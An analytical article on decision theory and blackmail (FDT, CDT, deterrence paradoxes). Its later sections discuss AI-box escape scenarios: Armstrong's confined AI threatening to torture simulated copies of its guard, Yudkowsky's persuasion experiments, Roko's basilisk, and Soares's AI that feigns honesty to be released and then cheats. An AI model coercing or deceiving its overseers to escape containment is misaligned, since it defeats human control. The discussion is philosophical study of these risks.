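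MacAskill's other main complaint is that FDT doesn't specify which predictions depend on the agent's decision function. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases her forecast on nationality. She may do better than chance, but she isn't running anything like the agent's reasoning, so FDT would seem to treat her forecast as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most real predictors would work in a similar way, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it.

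He then imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually develops into a sophisticated predictor. Somewhere along the series, FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. This seems the weaker part of his complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the dependence to be partial, so a forecast could count for a little more at each step. The advice would switch where one expected value overtook the other, as it does in any theory that compares expected values.

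His example of two calculators is harder to answer. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none and no sign where ours shows a minus. If the sign means the same there as here, the two machines compute different things, but if it means the opposite, they do the same sums in different notation. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs until somebody interprets its outputs, and therefore no fact about whether a predictor ran your algorithm.

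Schwarz has a related worry about the instruction to suppose that a function gave a different output. Mathematicians can derive anything from a false supposition, including a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars.

The uncertainty about predictors matters a great deal for threats, because a victim who follows FDT refuses a blackmailer only if the blackmailer's forecast depends on the victim's decision. Most real blackmailers probably fall between those who predict from a victim's nationality or income and those who have studied how a particular victim thinks. FDT has no agreed method for working out how much their forecasts depend on the victim's decision.

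FDT also considers how an agent's choice is linked to other people's choices, and Schwarz uses this in a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Followers of CDT in his position have no children and live much better lives. Refusing blackmail at least protects the refuser from some future demands, whereas this man makes himself miserable for the sake of an existence he already has.

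### The older quarrel over nuclear threats

Philosophers had argued about the same gap between disposition and act long before FDT. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996) traces it to strategic thinking in the 1950s. Strategists conceded that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but held that seriously threatening one could still be rational.

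The philosopher Gregory Kavka turned this into a puzzle in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He describes a nation that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against attack. The threat will work, but only if the nation really intends to retaliate. In the version in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the nation can't bluff because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

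In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) describes the paradox that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it, because retaliation would only inflict further, useless harm. Some philosophers escaped the paradox by saying that forming the intention was wrong after all. David Gauthier instead said that if the intention is rational, it is rational to carry it out. Dworkin (1985) says in *Nuclear Intentions* that Kavka and Lewis treated the threat and its execution as logically separate questions, while Gauthier thought a rational threat needed no separate justification when the time came to act on it.

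Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, poses the same problem without war or morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money hours before you were due to drink, and you could then change your mind. Kavka argued that a rational person would see that she would have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, so she could not sincerely form the intention tonight. Gauthier held that she could form the intention and that she should then drink.

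If the billionaire tests people's intentions by finding out what they would really do, the puzzle has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, and a follower of FDT drinks. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't mention Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which closely resemble FDT.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is uncomfortable for proponents of LDT. The nation and the blackmail victim use the same strategy, since each plans to respond to aggression in a way that will hurt both sides and hopes never to need the plan. An argument that the victim should stick to his refusal also seems to support launching the missiles.

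In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier himself later kept his claim for promises but gave it up for threats. The two differ in how things turn out for the person who acts. A hitchhiker who pays the driver is still better off than if he had never planned to pay, because he is alive, whereas a nation that retaliates after its threat has failed is worse off than if it had never made the threat.

This test also counts against refusing once the blackmail letter has arrived. An unlucky refuser who keeps to his policy ends up far worse off than if he had always meant to pay. So one can agree with LDT about the driver in the desert and still think the blackmail victim should pay.

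### What proponents reply

Proponents of LDT think Schwarz is mistaken to compare paying and refusing while holding the letter fixed. A commenter on his post argued that the victim's act and the blackmailer's forecast can't vary separately, so it makes no sense to count the losses of a refuser whom an infallible blackmailer would never have threatened. The commenter added that followers of FDT still do better on average when the blackmailer is fallible.

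Schwarz answered that he had always meant the blackmailer to be fallible, so his case is possible. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. CDT generally does better by that test, because a person who already has the letter saves money by paying.

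Another defender suggested that the victim can't assume he is real, since he may be only a hypothetical version of himself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This reply is fair if the blackmailer merely thinks about her victim, but it would be less convincing if she ran a detailed simulation of him.

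Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument that we should judge theories by the outcomes their followers get. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if we hoped our children would never learn the correct theory of rationality. MacAskill replies that the best theory for her to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else.

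Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. This excludes problems in which people are burned for their beliefs. They admit that they can't define the class exactly. Schwarz adds that a defender of CDT won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box.

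MacAskill thinks this argument confuses a standard for judging acts with a method for making decisions. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb such as keeping your queen back early. He proposes that we judge everything, including acts, rules and characters, by its causal consequences. We can then say that it is best to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, even though refusing is the wrong act. On his reading, FDT is a theory about which method to use, so it is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

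Proponents can accept much of this and present LDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself not to pay if you can do so before the blackmailer makes her forecast. You can't foresee every such situation, so you might resolve now to do whatever it would have been best to commit to in advance. If you keep this resolution, you will refuse the blackmailer and pay the driver, much as a follower of FDT would. You don't have to believe that your choice affects the past, and you can even admit that refusing is irrational at the moment you do it.

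This reading makes LDT easier to accept, but it depends on whether people can keep such a resolution when a letter or a bomb is in front of them. It also gives people no reason to refuse if they first hear of the idea after the letter has arrived. A CDT agent in Retro Blackmail has no reason to refuse either, because the researcher made her copy before the agent could commit to anything. Critics reject FDT because it gives even these agents a reason to refuse.

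### Which agents prosper?

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested claims about outcomes by having agents compete in a computer simulation. In each generation, agents played a game many times. The program then copied about 1% of them and removed about 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also changed 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

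| Game | Starting population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, with signals that identify the opponent's type 90% of the time | 10,000 agents: equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always defect (standing in for CDT) and agents that always cooperate | FDT agents came to dominate |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time | 3,000 agents: half FDT, half CDT | FDT agents took over quickly, and did so even from a population that was all CDT at the start |
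| Guessing two thirds of the average guess | 10,000 agents: equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers | The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the other player scored 1. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated they were facing another FDT agent. In the first generation this gave them an expected score of 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

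The FDT agents' advantage depended on recognising each other. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but they took over once it was right about 65% of the time. They also won when defectors greatly outnumbered them at the start, but only because mutation kept adding new FDT agents. Without mutation, the defectors kept their lead of about nine to one.

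Topper shows that agents who can read each other a little better than chance may gain a lot from FDT. This is weaker evidence about blackmail, because none of the three games contains a threat. The design also favours FDT, because the program makes FDT agents act alike when they receive the same signal and gives them this information. The CDT agents can't commit to anything beforehand, and there are no EDT agents.

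With threats in the game, the result would depend on the blackmailer. If she can reliably tell refusers from payers, refusers get fewer letters, lose less and spread. Suppose instead that she can't, and that carrying out the mechanical blackmailer's threat costs her only $10. Threats would then be profitable until about 99% of her targets refused. Until that point each refuser loses a thousand times as much as each payer, so a small group that always refused would die out long before it could stop her. Followers of FDT would see this and pay, but then do no better than followers of CDT.

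Another, more general reason to doubt that competition favours theories like FDT is that competition rewards what agents do, whatever theory led them to do it. A follower of CDT who expects blackmail can commit to refusing and get the same protection. Two agents who try to follow FDT may also understand a situation so differently that we can't infer much about one's choice from the other's. And some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can settle only on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

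Schwarz suggests that an even simpler way to build an agent that refuses is to change what it wants. A follower of CDT who is proud enough would rather suffer than submit. To refuse the mechanical blackmailer, he would have to value his pride at more than $999,000, the extra money that refusing costs him. A blackmailer who knew this would leave him alone, as she would a follower of FDT. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would choose a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. He may well be right that evolution took this route with people. If so, the fact that stubborn people attract fewer threats is no evidence for LDT.

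### How much depends on the word "rational"

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "rational". If MacAskill calls an act rational when it has the best consequences from now on, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it rational when it belongs to the best policy, they can agree on every fact about the blackmail victim.

Redefining "rational" won't settle what the victim should do. Suppose a computer program receives the mechanical blackmailer's letter moments after someone first switches the program on. It has never made a resolution, and its designer gave it neither pride nor a rule about blackmail. MacAskill would advise it to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares would advise it to refuse, provided that the blackmailer's forecast depended on how the program decides and that she almost never makes mistakes. Even a convinced follower of FDT would therefore first have to find out how she made her forecast.

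## A confined machine that threatens to torture copies of its guard

A blackmailer could predict her victim's response very accurately by running a copy of the victim and watching what it does. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a thought experiment on *Less Wrong*, "The AI in a box boxes you", in which a machine claims it can run such copies and threatens to torture them.

The machine is a powerful AI that has been "boxed", or isolated from the world except for limited communication with a human guard. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, the AI may find another way to act on the world, or it may persuade the guard to release it. Yudkowsky tested the second risk by playing the AI in two-hour typed conversations, and at least two sceptics agreed to let him out.

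Armstrong's guard, Dave, has already turned the machine down and is about to leave the terminal. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him. Each copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive everything he has experienced since. Each copy that then decides not to release the machine will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. The machine then asks Dave how certain he is that he is really outside the box.

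The machine can't torture the Dave standing outside. Its threat gives him a reason to comply only if he might be one of the copies, or if he cares what happens to them.

### Copies that forecast and copies that suffer

A blackmailer can use a simulated copy of a person to find out what that person would do, and she can also hurt the copy.

Predicting a person's choice raises a puzzle even in Newcomb's problem, where nobody hurts anyone. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* argues that an accurate predictor would have to measure the participant's brain and simulate her thinking on a very powerful computer. If a mind depends only on what a brain does, and not on what the brain is made of, the simulation is conscious too, and the participant can't know that she isn't the simulation. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reaches the same conclusion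 by a different argument. The participant could base her choice on anything, even on whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an odd number of letters, so a reliable predictor would need what amounts to another copy of her.

This gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take one box. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. But it notes that a simulated participant's decision may not affect her own fate, because the real participant collects the money.

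In Armstrong's scenario, a copy has its own stake in the choice, because it will suffer if it refuses. But a machine could run a copy to see what Dave will do and then switch it off painlessly, or it could torture copies without ever using their answers. Fear of the threat depends on the copies suffering, whereas the argument that refusal deters the threat depends on the machine using them to predict Dave's choice.

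### How likely Dave is to be a copy

The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar threat a few years earlier, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with experiences indistinguishable from his. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the Force will torture him unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

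Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident of being the duplicate as of being himself. Uncertainty of this kind, about which person in the world one is, is called self-locating. His argument uses a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep after tossing a coin with a 10% chance of heads. It runs as follows:

- When Al wakes, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
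- Learning that he is Al should not change this, since the researchers make the duplicate however the coin lands.
- Learning that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, should not change it either.

Elga defends the last step by imagining that the researchers wake only one of the two, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up knows exactly this much. He has still learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake up in this state of mind either way. If *a* is Al's credence that he is Al, the last step requires

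$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a+0.9(1-a)}=0.1,$$

and the only solution is *a* = 1/2.

Critics reply that only someone who already accepts equal credences would accept the last step. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind confuse risk with uncertainty, roughly by treating having no idea of the odds as knowing that they are even. He also argues that such principles can lead to incoherent beliefs.

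If we extend Elga's principle to *N* copies, Dave's credence that he is one of them is *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 50% for one copy, 90% for nine and 99.9999% for a million. Even if Dave thought he was a thousand times less likely to be any particular one of the million copies than to be the original, he would still be 99.9% sure that he was a copy. Weatherson's point about uncertainty is a bigger problem, because someone who has no definite odds for each copy can't do this calculation.

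Now suppose that Dave cares only about his own fate and treats his choice as affecting nobody else. Let *T* be the harm that torture does to one copy and *R* the harm that release would do to the original. Refusing costs him *T* if he is a copy, and releasing the machine costs him *R* if he is the original. He therefore complies when

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,T > \frac{1}{N+1}\,R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad NT > R.$$

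With a million copies, the guard refuses only if releasing the machine would be more than a million times as bad for him as a thousand years of torture. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* describes a version with a trillion minds, in which the machine makes release even more attractive by also promising endless euphoria to every copy that opens the box.

Elga concludes, uneasily, that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could then have made thousands of its own, and he could have made millions. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a kinder version of the same defence, a promise that a future friendly AI will simulate the guard's situation many times and reward the copies that refuse. The commenter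 thought a machine in a box could never run as many copies. But it is hard to see why either side should win this way, since each can add copies as long as it has computers to run them.

The calculation also assumes that the copies exist whatever Dave decides, but in Armstrong's wording the machine makes them only if the original refuses. So if Dave is sure that he will release the machine, he must be the original and has no selfish reason to release it. If he is sure that he will refuse, he is probably a copy and has a strong reason to comply. A selfish follower of CDT who reasons this way can't settle on either answer. One commenter argued that Dave could not be a copy, because the machine was still waiting for his reply and so had not made any copies yet. But a copy made later would hear the same words and wrongly conclude that it was the original.

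### One answer for the guard and every copy

Under LDT, Dave asks what his decision function should output when he reads the threat. The original and all his exact copies compute the same function from the same inputs, so they all give the same answer. Only the original's answer can open the box, so a copy that chooses release escapes torture without freeing the machine.

Let *G* be what the machine gains by getting out and *K* what it spends on carrying out the torture.

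| Output of Dave's decision function | The machine makes the threat | The machine makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Machine gains *G*, Dave loses *R* | No change |
| Refuse | Machine loses *K*, each copy suffers *T* | No change |

As in Mechanical Blackmail, Dave refuses, and a machine that foresees this does better to stay silent.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky said that he always presses the reset button in such situations and so will never find himself in one. His point was that any AI able to simulate him would know that it had nothing to gain by threatening him. But he admitted that he couldn't derive the rule he wanted, which was to ignore all blackmail and respond to offers that benefit both sides, because it relied on parts of his decision theory that nobody had worked out.

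It might seem that LDT favours refusal simply because all the copies answer alike, but that is not enough. If the machine were certain to torture every copy that refused, whatever it foresaw, a Dave who cared about the copies would compare *NT* with *R*, just as the selfish guard does. Refusal has a further advantage only if the machine's forecast affects whether it makes the threat. If it wrongly threatens a refuser with probability *q*, Dave should refuse when

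$$q < \frac{R}{NT}.$$

This is the condition from Mechanical Blackmail, with release as the demand and the torture of all the copies as the damage. Suppose that release would be as bad as torturing 1,000 people, and the machine threatens to torture a million. Dave should refuse only if it threatens fewer than one refuser in a thousand. The machine can make this condition arbitrarily strict by threatening to torture more copies, so a follower of LDT who cares about the copies can't refuse such threats unconditionally. But many commenters expected a machine that would say such things to kill or torture everybody once it was free. If *R* is larger than *NT*, Dave should refuse however badly the machine predicts him.

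A guard who cares only about the original has an easier decision if he is updateless. Before the conversation, he knows that he is the original and that he won't feel any copy's pain, so he loses nothing by adopting a policy of refusing. Dr. Evil considers similar reasoning before the message arrives, that if anyone duplicates him, it will be tough luck for the duplicate. Elga rejects this reasoning because once there is a duplicate, Dr. Evil should doubt which of the two he is. An updateless guard can accept those doubts and still keep to his policy. Any copy that inherits the policy then suffers for a rule that benefits someone else, as does the person looking at MacAskill's bomb.

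Other commenters thought refusal needed no special decision theory. One argued that Dave should refuse either way, because if he is inside the box he can't release the machine, and if he is outside the machine can't torture him. This argument works for a guard who cares only about the outside world, but not for one who fears torture, because a copy can save itself by choosing release even though nothing outside changes. Another commenter accepted that the copies' suffering matters morally but said that they "also get a vote", so if a trillion copies would each choose torture to save humanity, the original shouldn't overrule them out of pity.

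### When the copies are already running

Wei Dai pointed out that the machine could have made a stronger threat by saying that it had already simulated Dave and that, by the time he decided, it would have tortured or spared the copies depending on what they did. It would then be too late for Dave to save any of them by pressing reset.

Here the copies don't wait for the original to refuse, so the *N*/(*N* + 1) calculation applies without the complication in Armstrong's wording. Refusal can still remove the machine's motive. If the machine runs a copy of Dave and sees him refuse, it learns that threatening the original will fail and that torturing anybody will gain it nothing. But it has to threaten at least one copy to learn this. A committed refuser who hears the threat may well be that copy, and a machine with no other use for him would switch him off.

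Being a refuser can protect Dave only if the machine looks at the forecast before it decides to torture. If it has set the torture to start automatically for every copy that refuses, without considering how refusal would affect its chances of release, his only reason to refuse is that release would be worse than the torture.

One commenter offered a harsher version aimed at followers of EDT. If the guard refuses, the machine will simulate millions of minds facing the same choice and torture them all, whatever they answer. A copy can't save itself by complying, so a selfish follower of CDT has no reason to comply. But if the copies choose as the original does, releasing the machine would be evidence that the original had complied and that there were no copies. A follower of EDT may release the machine for much the same reason that she pays the sender of the termite letter.

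### When torture costs the machine almost nothing

Several readers doubted that the machine would carry out its threat. Once Dave has refused, torturing copies for thousands of years would use up computing time that the machine could spend planning its next escape attempt. It also can't prove to him that the copies exist, so it could lie about them instead of making them. This is Schelling's ordinary problem of making a threat believable. Armstrong later asked readers to consider a machine that Dave knows to be trustworthy by design, which removes the problem. Some replied that nobody could trust the design of a machine that made such a threat.

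If the torture takes almost no resources, refusal does much less to deter threats. A machine that is certain Dave will refuse gains nothing by threatening him, but it loses almost nothing either. If *G* is a million times *K*, the calculation for a mixed group implies that the threat is worth making if just over one guard in a million would give in. A guard who simply says no can then justify refusing only by the harm that releasing the machine would do.

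Yudkowsky's reset button changes this, because a failed threat then leaves the machine worse off even if torture takes little effort. If the machine would rather stay in its box than be reset, a guard known to press the button when threatened removes its motive for making the threat. The button has no such effect if the machine expects to be reset anyway.

### When Dave can't tell whether the machine can simulate him

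Many commenters thought the machine was bluffing. It has only communicated with Dave through a text terminal, and one commenter compared reconstructing a person from small talk to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Another objected that a copy need not be accurate, because an inaccurate copy would not know what the original was like.

How worried Dave should be depends on how he divides his credence between worlds with copies and worlds without them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. An approach called halfing leaves the agent's credence in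 tails at 1/2, because she would face the problem at least once either way. Her chance of being the simulation is then 1/4. If she instead gives equal credence to being real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails, that chance is 1/3.

The two methods give Dave very different answers. Suppose he sees a 0.1% chance that the machine can run a million copies of him. Halfing gives him a chance of just under 0.1% of being a copy, while weighting each possible world by the number of people in his position gives about 99.9%. Elga's principle doesn't decide between them, because it covers only people within the same possible world. Elga calls extending it across worlds absurd, since everyone would then have to be as confident of being a deceived brain in a vat as of being who they think they are. Halfing seems safer here, because the other method lets a liar make Dave more afraid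 just by claiming a larger number of copies. The danger still isn't negligible under halfing, since a 0.1% chance of a thousand years of torture amounts to a year of torture on average.

If the machine can't simulate Dave, it has no copies of him to torture or learn from. Making the threat still takes no effort, so the machine may try it on every guard in case one believes it. Dave's refusal doesn't remove that motive, but he should still refuse because releasing the machine is dangerous and the threat is probably empty.

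A machine that can simulate Dave exactly can also find out that he refuses. One commenter suggested replying to the machine that if it can't predict Dave well enough to know that the threat will fail, nothing it simulates could be him. This is persuasive for perfect copies but weaker for approximate ones. The machine might simulate people who closely resemble Dave, or who suffer just as he would, but who would not press reset. The machine would learn little about Dave from their answers, so his refusal might not deter it, and it could still torture them.

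## Roko's basilisk: punishment by a machine that does not yet exist

The guard in Armstrong's story reads the threat on his screen, but in Roko's basilisk, a more notorious thought experiment from the same year, nobody sends one. The target works out for himself that a future AI would want him to feel threatened, and he cannot ask whether he is right. Such influence is acausal, meaning that it depends on prediction or shared reasoning, with no signal passing between the parties.

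A *Less Wrong* user called Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010, in a post about people who donate money to prevent human extinction. His AI is the benevolent one that Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build, which would act on humanity's idealised wishes. Roko wrote that it might have committed itself to punish everyone who had known about the danger and had not donated all their disposable income. He thought this would be unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account of the affair, explains the AI's supposed motive: more than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them has a reason to want to exist as early as possible.

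The argument needs six premises:

1. Someone will eventually build an immensely powerful AI that, by its own values, should have existed sooner.
2. The AI will be able to harm people who could have helped and didn't, either in person or by simulating them after their deaths, and these people care about that now.
3. It will be willing to harm them even though the punishment comes too late to bring any help.
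4. People today can foresee its behaviour well enough for their own choices to depend on whether it would really punish them.
5. The prospect of punishment makes them help more than they otherwise would.
6. No other possible AI gives them an equally strong reason to do the opposite.

If all of this is true, anyone who understands the argument should give everything they can. People who have never thought about such an AI are safe, because a threat can't influence someone who is unaware of it. Reading the post would therefore endanger the reader, and *Less Wrong* users named the idea after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

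Roko's proposed way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly intend to donate the winnings. He believed that every ticket wins in some branch of the quantum universe, so this would count as doing one's part. But his main conclusion was about the design of the AI. Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) points out that Roko was arguing against building such a machine, though later accounts often described his post as an appeal for donations. When a commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than more money, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

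### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky, the site's founder, called Roko an idiot and within four hours deleted the post and all its comments. He banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015. Many people outside the site concluded that its users believed the argument and were afraid of it.

Yudkowsky later gave a different explanation on Reddit. He said he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but he was shocked that Roko had immediately published an idea he believed would get its readers tortured. He also feared that some variant nobody had thought of yet might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that would justify the risk. Roko's post had mentioned a person at the institute who was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want others to have them. He has since called removing the post "a huge mistake".

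There is little evidence about what readers believed. Bensinger says that other users promptly rejected Roko's main points, and that nobody has produced an example of the argument being used to raise money. One commenter replied that many users rejected the argument as Roko had stated it but thought that something similar might work. The ban suggests that Yudkowsky, at least, thought so too.

A 2016 survey of *Less Wrong* users and former users asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% said yes. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and some may have felt anxious without believing the argument. Roko himself was worried, and a few months after his post he wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas.

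### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Once the AI exists, nothing it does can make its creation happen sooner. Torturing people for what they failed to do decades earlier would use up resources and gain it nothing. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would therefore leave them alone. It would not need to punish them as a warning to others either, because nobody will have a second chance to create it.

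LDT's proponents use the theory to dismiss the basilisk, but it also gives the AI a possible motive to punish. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that follows LDT pays the driver even after reaching the city. An AI that follows LDT might likewise punish people after it exists, if their earlier forecasts depended on whether it would.

The human's decision theory matters less than the AI's, because only the AI needs a non-causal reason to act. If the AI really is going to punish those who don't help, then not helping now will cause suffering later, so even a follower of CDT has a causal reason to help. This contradicts David Auerbach's claim in *Slate* in 2014 that the basilisk was a danger only to people who accepted ideas such as timeless decision theory.

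Even an AI that follows LDT has no use for a policy of punishment unless the policy changes what people do. Let *B* be the value to the AI of one person's help, and *K* the cost of punishing one person. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the person helps if the AI is of the kind that punishes, and *h*<sub>0</sub> the chance that he helps if it isn't. Punishing is the better policy only when

$$(h_1-h_0)\,B > (1-h_1)\,K.$$

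People who help out of groundless fear do nothing to satisfy this condition. Suppose that 1% of those who read about the basilisk donate all their money, whatever the future AI is like. An AI that would never hurt anyone then receives the same donations as one that would, so torturing the other 99% would only waste resources.

Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that an AI that could influence people by threatening punishment would much prefer them to believe in the punishment without its having to carry it out. In the comments on Bensinger's post, a critic objected that an AI with this attitude would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although the argument assumes an AI that takes one. Bensinger answered that an LDT agent takes one box only because the story makes it impossible to fool the predictor. If the agent could make the predictor expect one-boxing and then take both, it would. Another commenter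 asked how anyone could know the threat was empty if the AI was so good at deceiving people. Bensinger replied that the AI would have to deceive people who lived before it existed, and they have only their own crude idea of it to go on.

### Telling a punisher from a bluffer

The argument depends on whether people today can tell what the AI would do. Yudkowsky has said that even if the rest of the argument were right, it would take more technical knowledge of the AI than anyone on Earth has, including him. RationalWiki compares a human trying to model a superintelligence to an ant trying to model a human.

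Soares worked out the same difficulty for promises in 2022. He was answering people who hoped that an AI with no interest in human welfare might still leave humanity part of the universe as its side of a bargain. In his example, an AI wants only to make paperclips, and humans have locked it in a box. They offer to release it if it will later spend half the universe on what they value. Both sides would gain, since the AI gets no paperclips if it stays in the box.

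Once released, the AI can take everything, and it will consider whether the humans would still have released it if it were going to cheat. Suppose they looked at its code, didn't fully understand it, and guessed a 50% chance that it would keep its side of the deal. They expected to get a quarter of the universe on average, so they let it out. They would also have released every treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so this one loses nothing by cheating.

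Soares gives no formula, but the condition is simple. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the humans release an AI that would keep the bargain, and *r*<sub>0</sub> the chance that they release one that would break it. An honest AI gets half the universe if they release it and a dishonest one gets all of it, so honesty is the better policy only if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_1 > r_0.$$

The humans must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. The AI has a reason to help them see that it is honest, but an even stronger reason to seem honest when it isn't. Soares imagines an AI with a password hidden in a part of its mind that humans can't read. It keeps its bargains only with parties who understand it well enough to find the password, so it can cheat humans and still trade with other superintelligences. He thinks people who could rule out such tricks would probably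 know enough to build an AI that helped them without any bargain.

The same reasoning applies to threats. If people can't distinguish an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't, *h*<sub>1</sub> equals *h*<sub>0</sub>, and the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Roko's readers had only a description of a machine that nobody knew how to build, so they were less able to judge than the humans with the box, who at least have a program to examine.

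In one respect, though, the point is weaker against threats. Soares's AI must give up half the universe to keep the bargain, while torturing a simulated person might take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. Suppose that people's guesses about the AI are slightly better than chance, so that 1.1% of them help if it would punish and 1% help if it wouldn't. Under the condition, punishing is then worthwhile if one person's help is worth more than 989 times the resources needed to punish one person. That is possible if torture takes few enough resources. So a threat might succeed even if humans can read the AI only a little, whereas a promise fails unless they can read it well.

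People who worry about the basilisk use this gap. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, another *Less Wrong* post, considers a version in which the AI tortures simulations of the people it has identified. The post argues that a superintelligence would probably consider ideas that might have influenced its creators, especially if timeless decision theory is as widely relevant as its supporters think. Perhaps, then, a human doesn't need to know the AI's code, and might reach the same conclusion about punishment as the AI by thinking about the problem in the same way.

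Even if the human and the AI think about the same problem, the threat works only if the human would have reached a different conclusion if the AI were going to decide differently. Someone frightened by a disturbing post would have been just as frightened if every future AI were harmless, so the AI can't make him donate more by actually torturing anyone.

### Other machines with other demands

Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to imagine an opposing AI that punished people for doing what Roko's AI wanted. Critics make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. They say there might also be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In 2020 Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and accepted that it had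 the same flaw.

Suppose that helping costs you *C* and the punishment would cost you *T*. If *a* is the chance that some AI will punish you for not helping, and *b* the chance that some AI will punish you for helping, fear gives you a reason to help only when

$$(a-b)\,T > C.$$

Roko discusses *a* and leaves out *b*. Anyone who wants to act on his argument has to know which is larger, and which acts would help the particular AI they fear. If several groups are trying to build different AIs, money that helps one group may make another group's AI less likely.

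A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagined the rivals competing for supporters. Roko's AI offers only an escape from torture, so people would prefer to support one that also rewarded its helpers. They would like it even better if it asked for a single cent instead of their whole income. They would most prefer an AI that gave rewards and tortured nobody, since most people would rather live in a world with less suffering. Another commenter replied that an AI could promise all this and deliver none of it. That is true, and it is Soares's problem again, but it undermines the threats as much as the promises.

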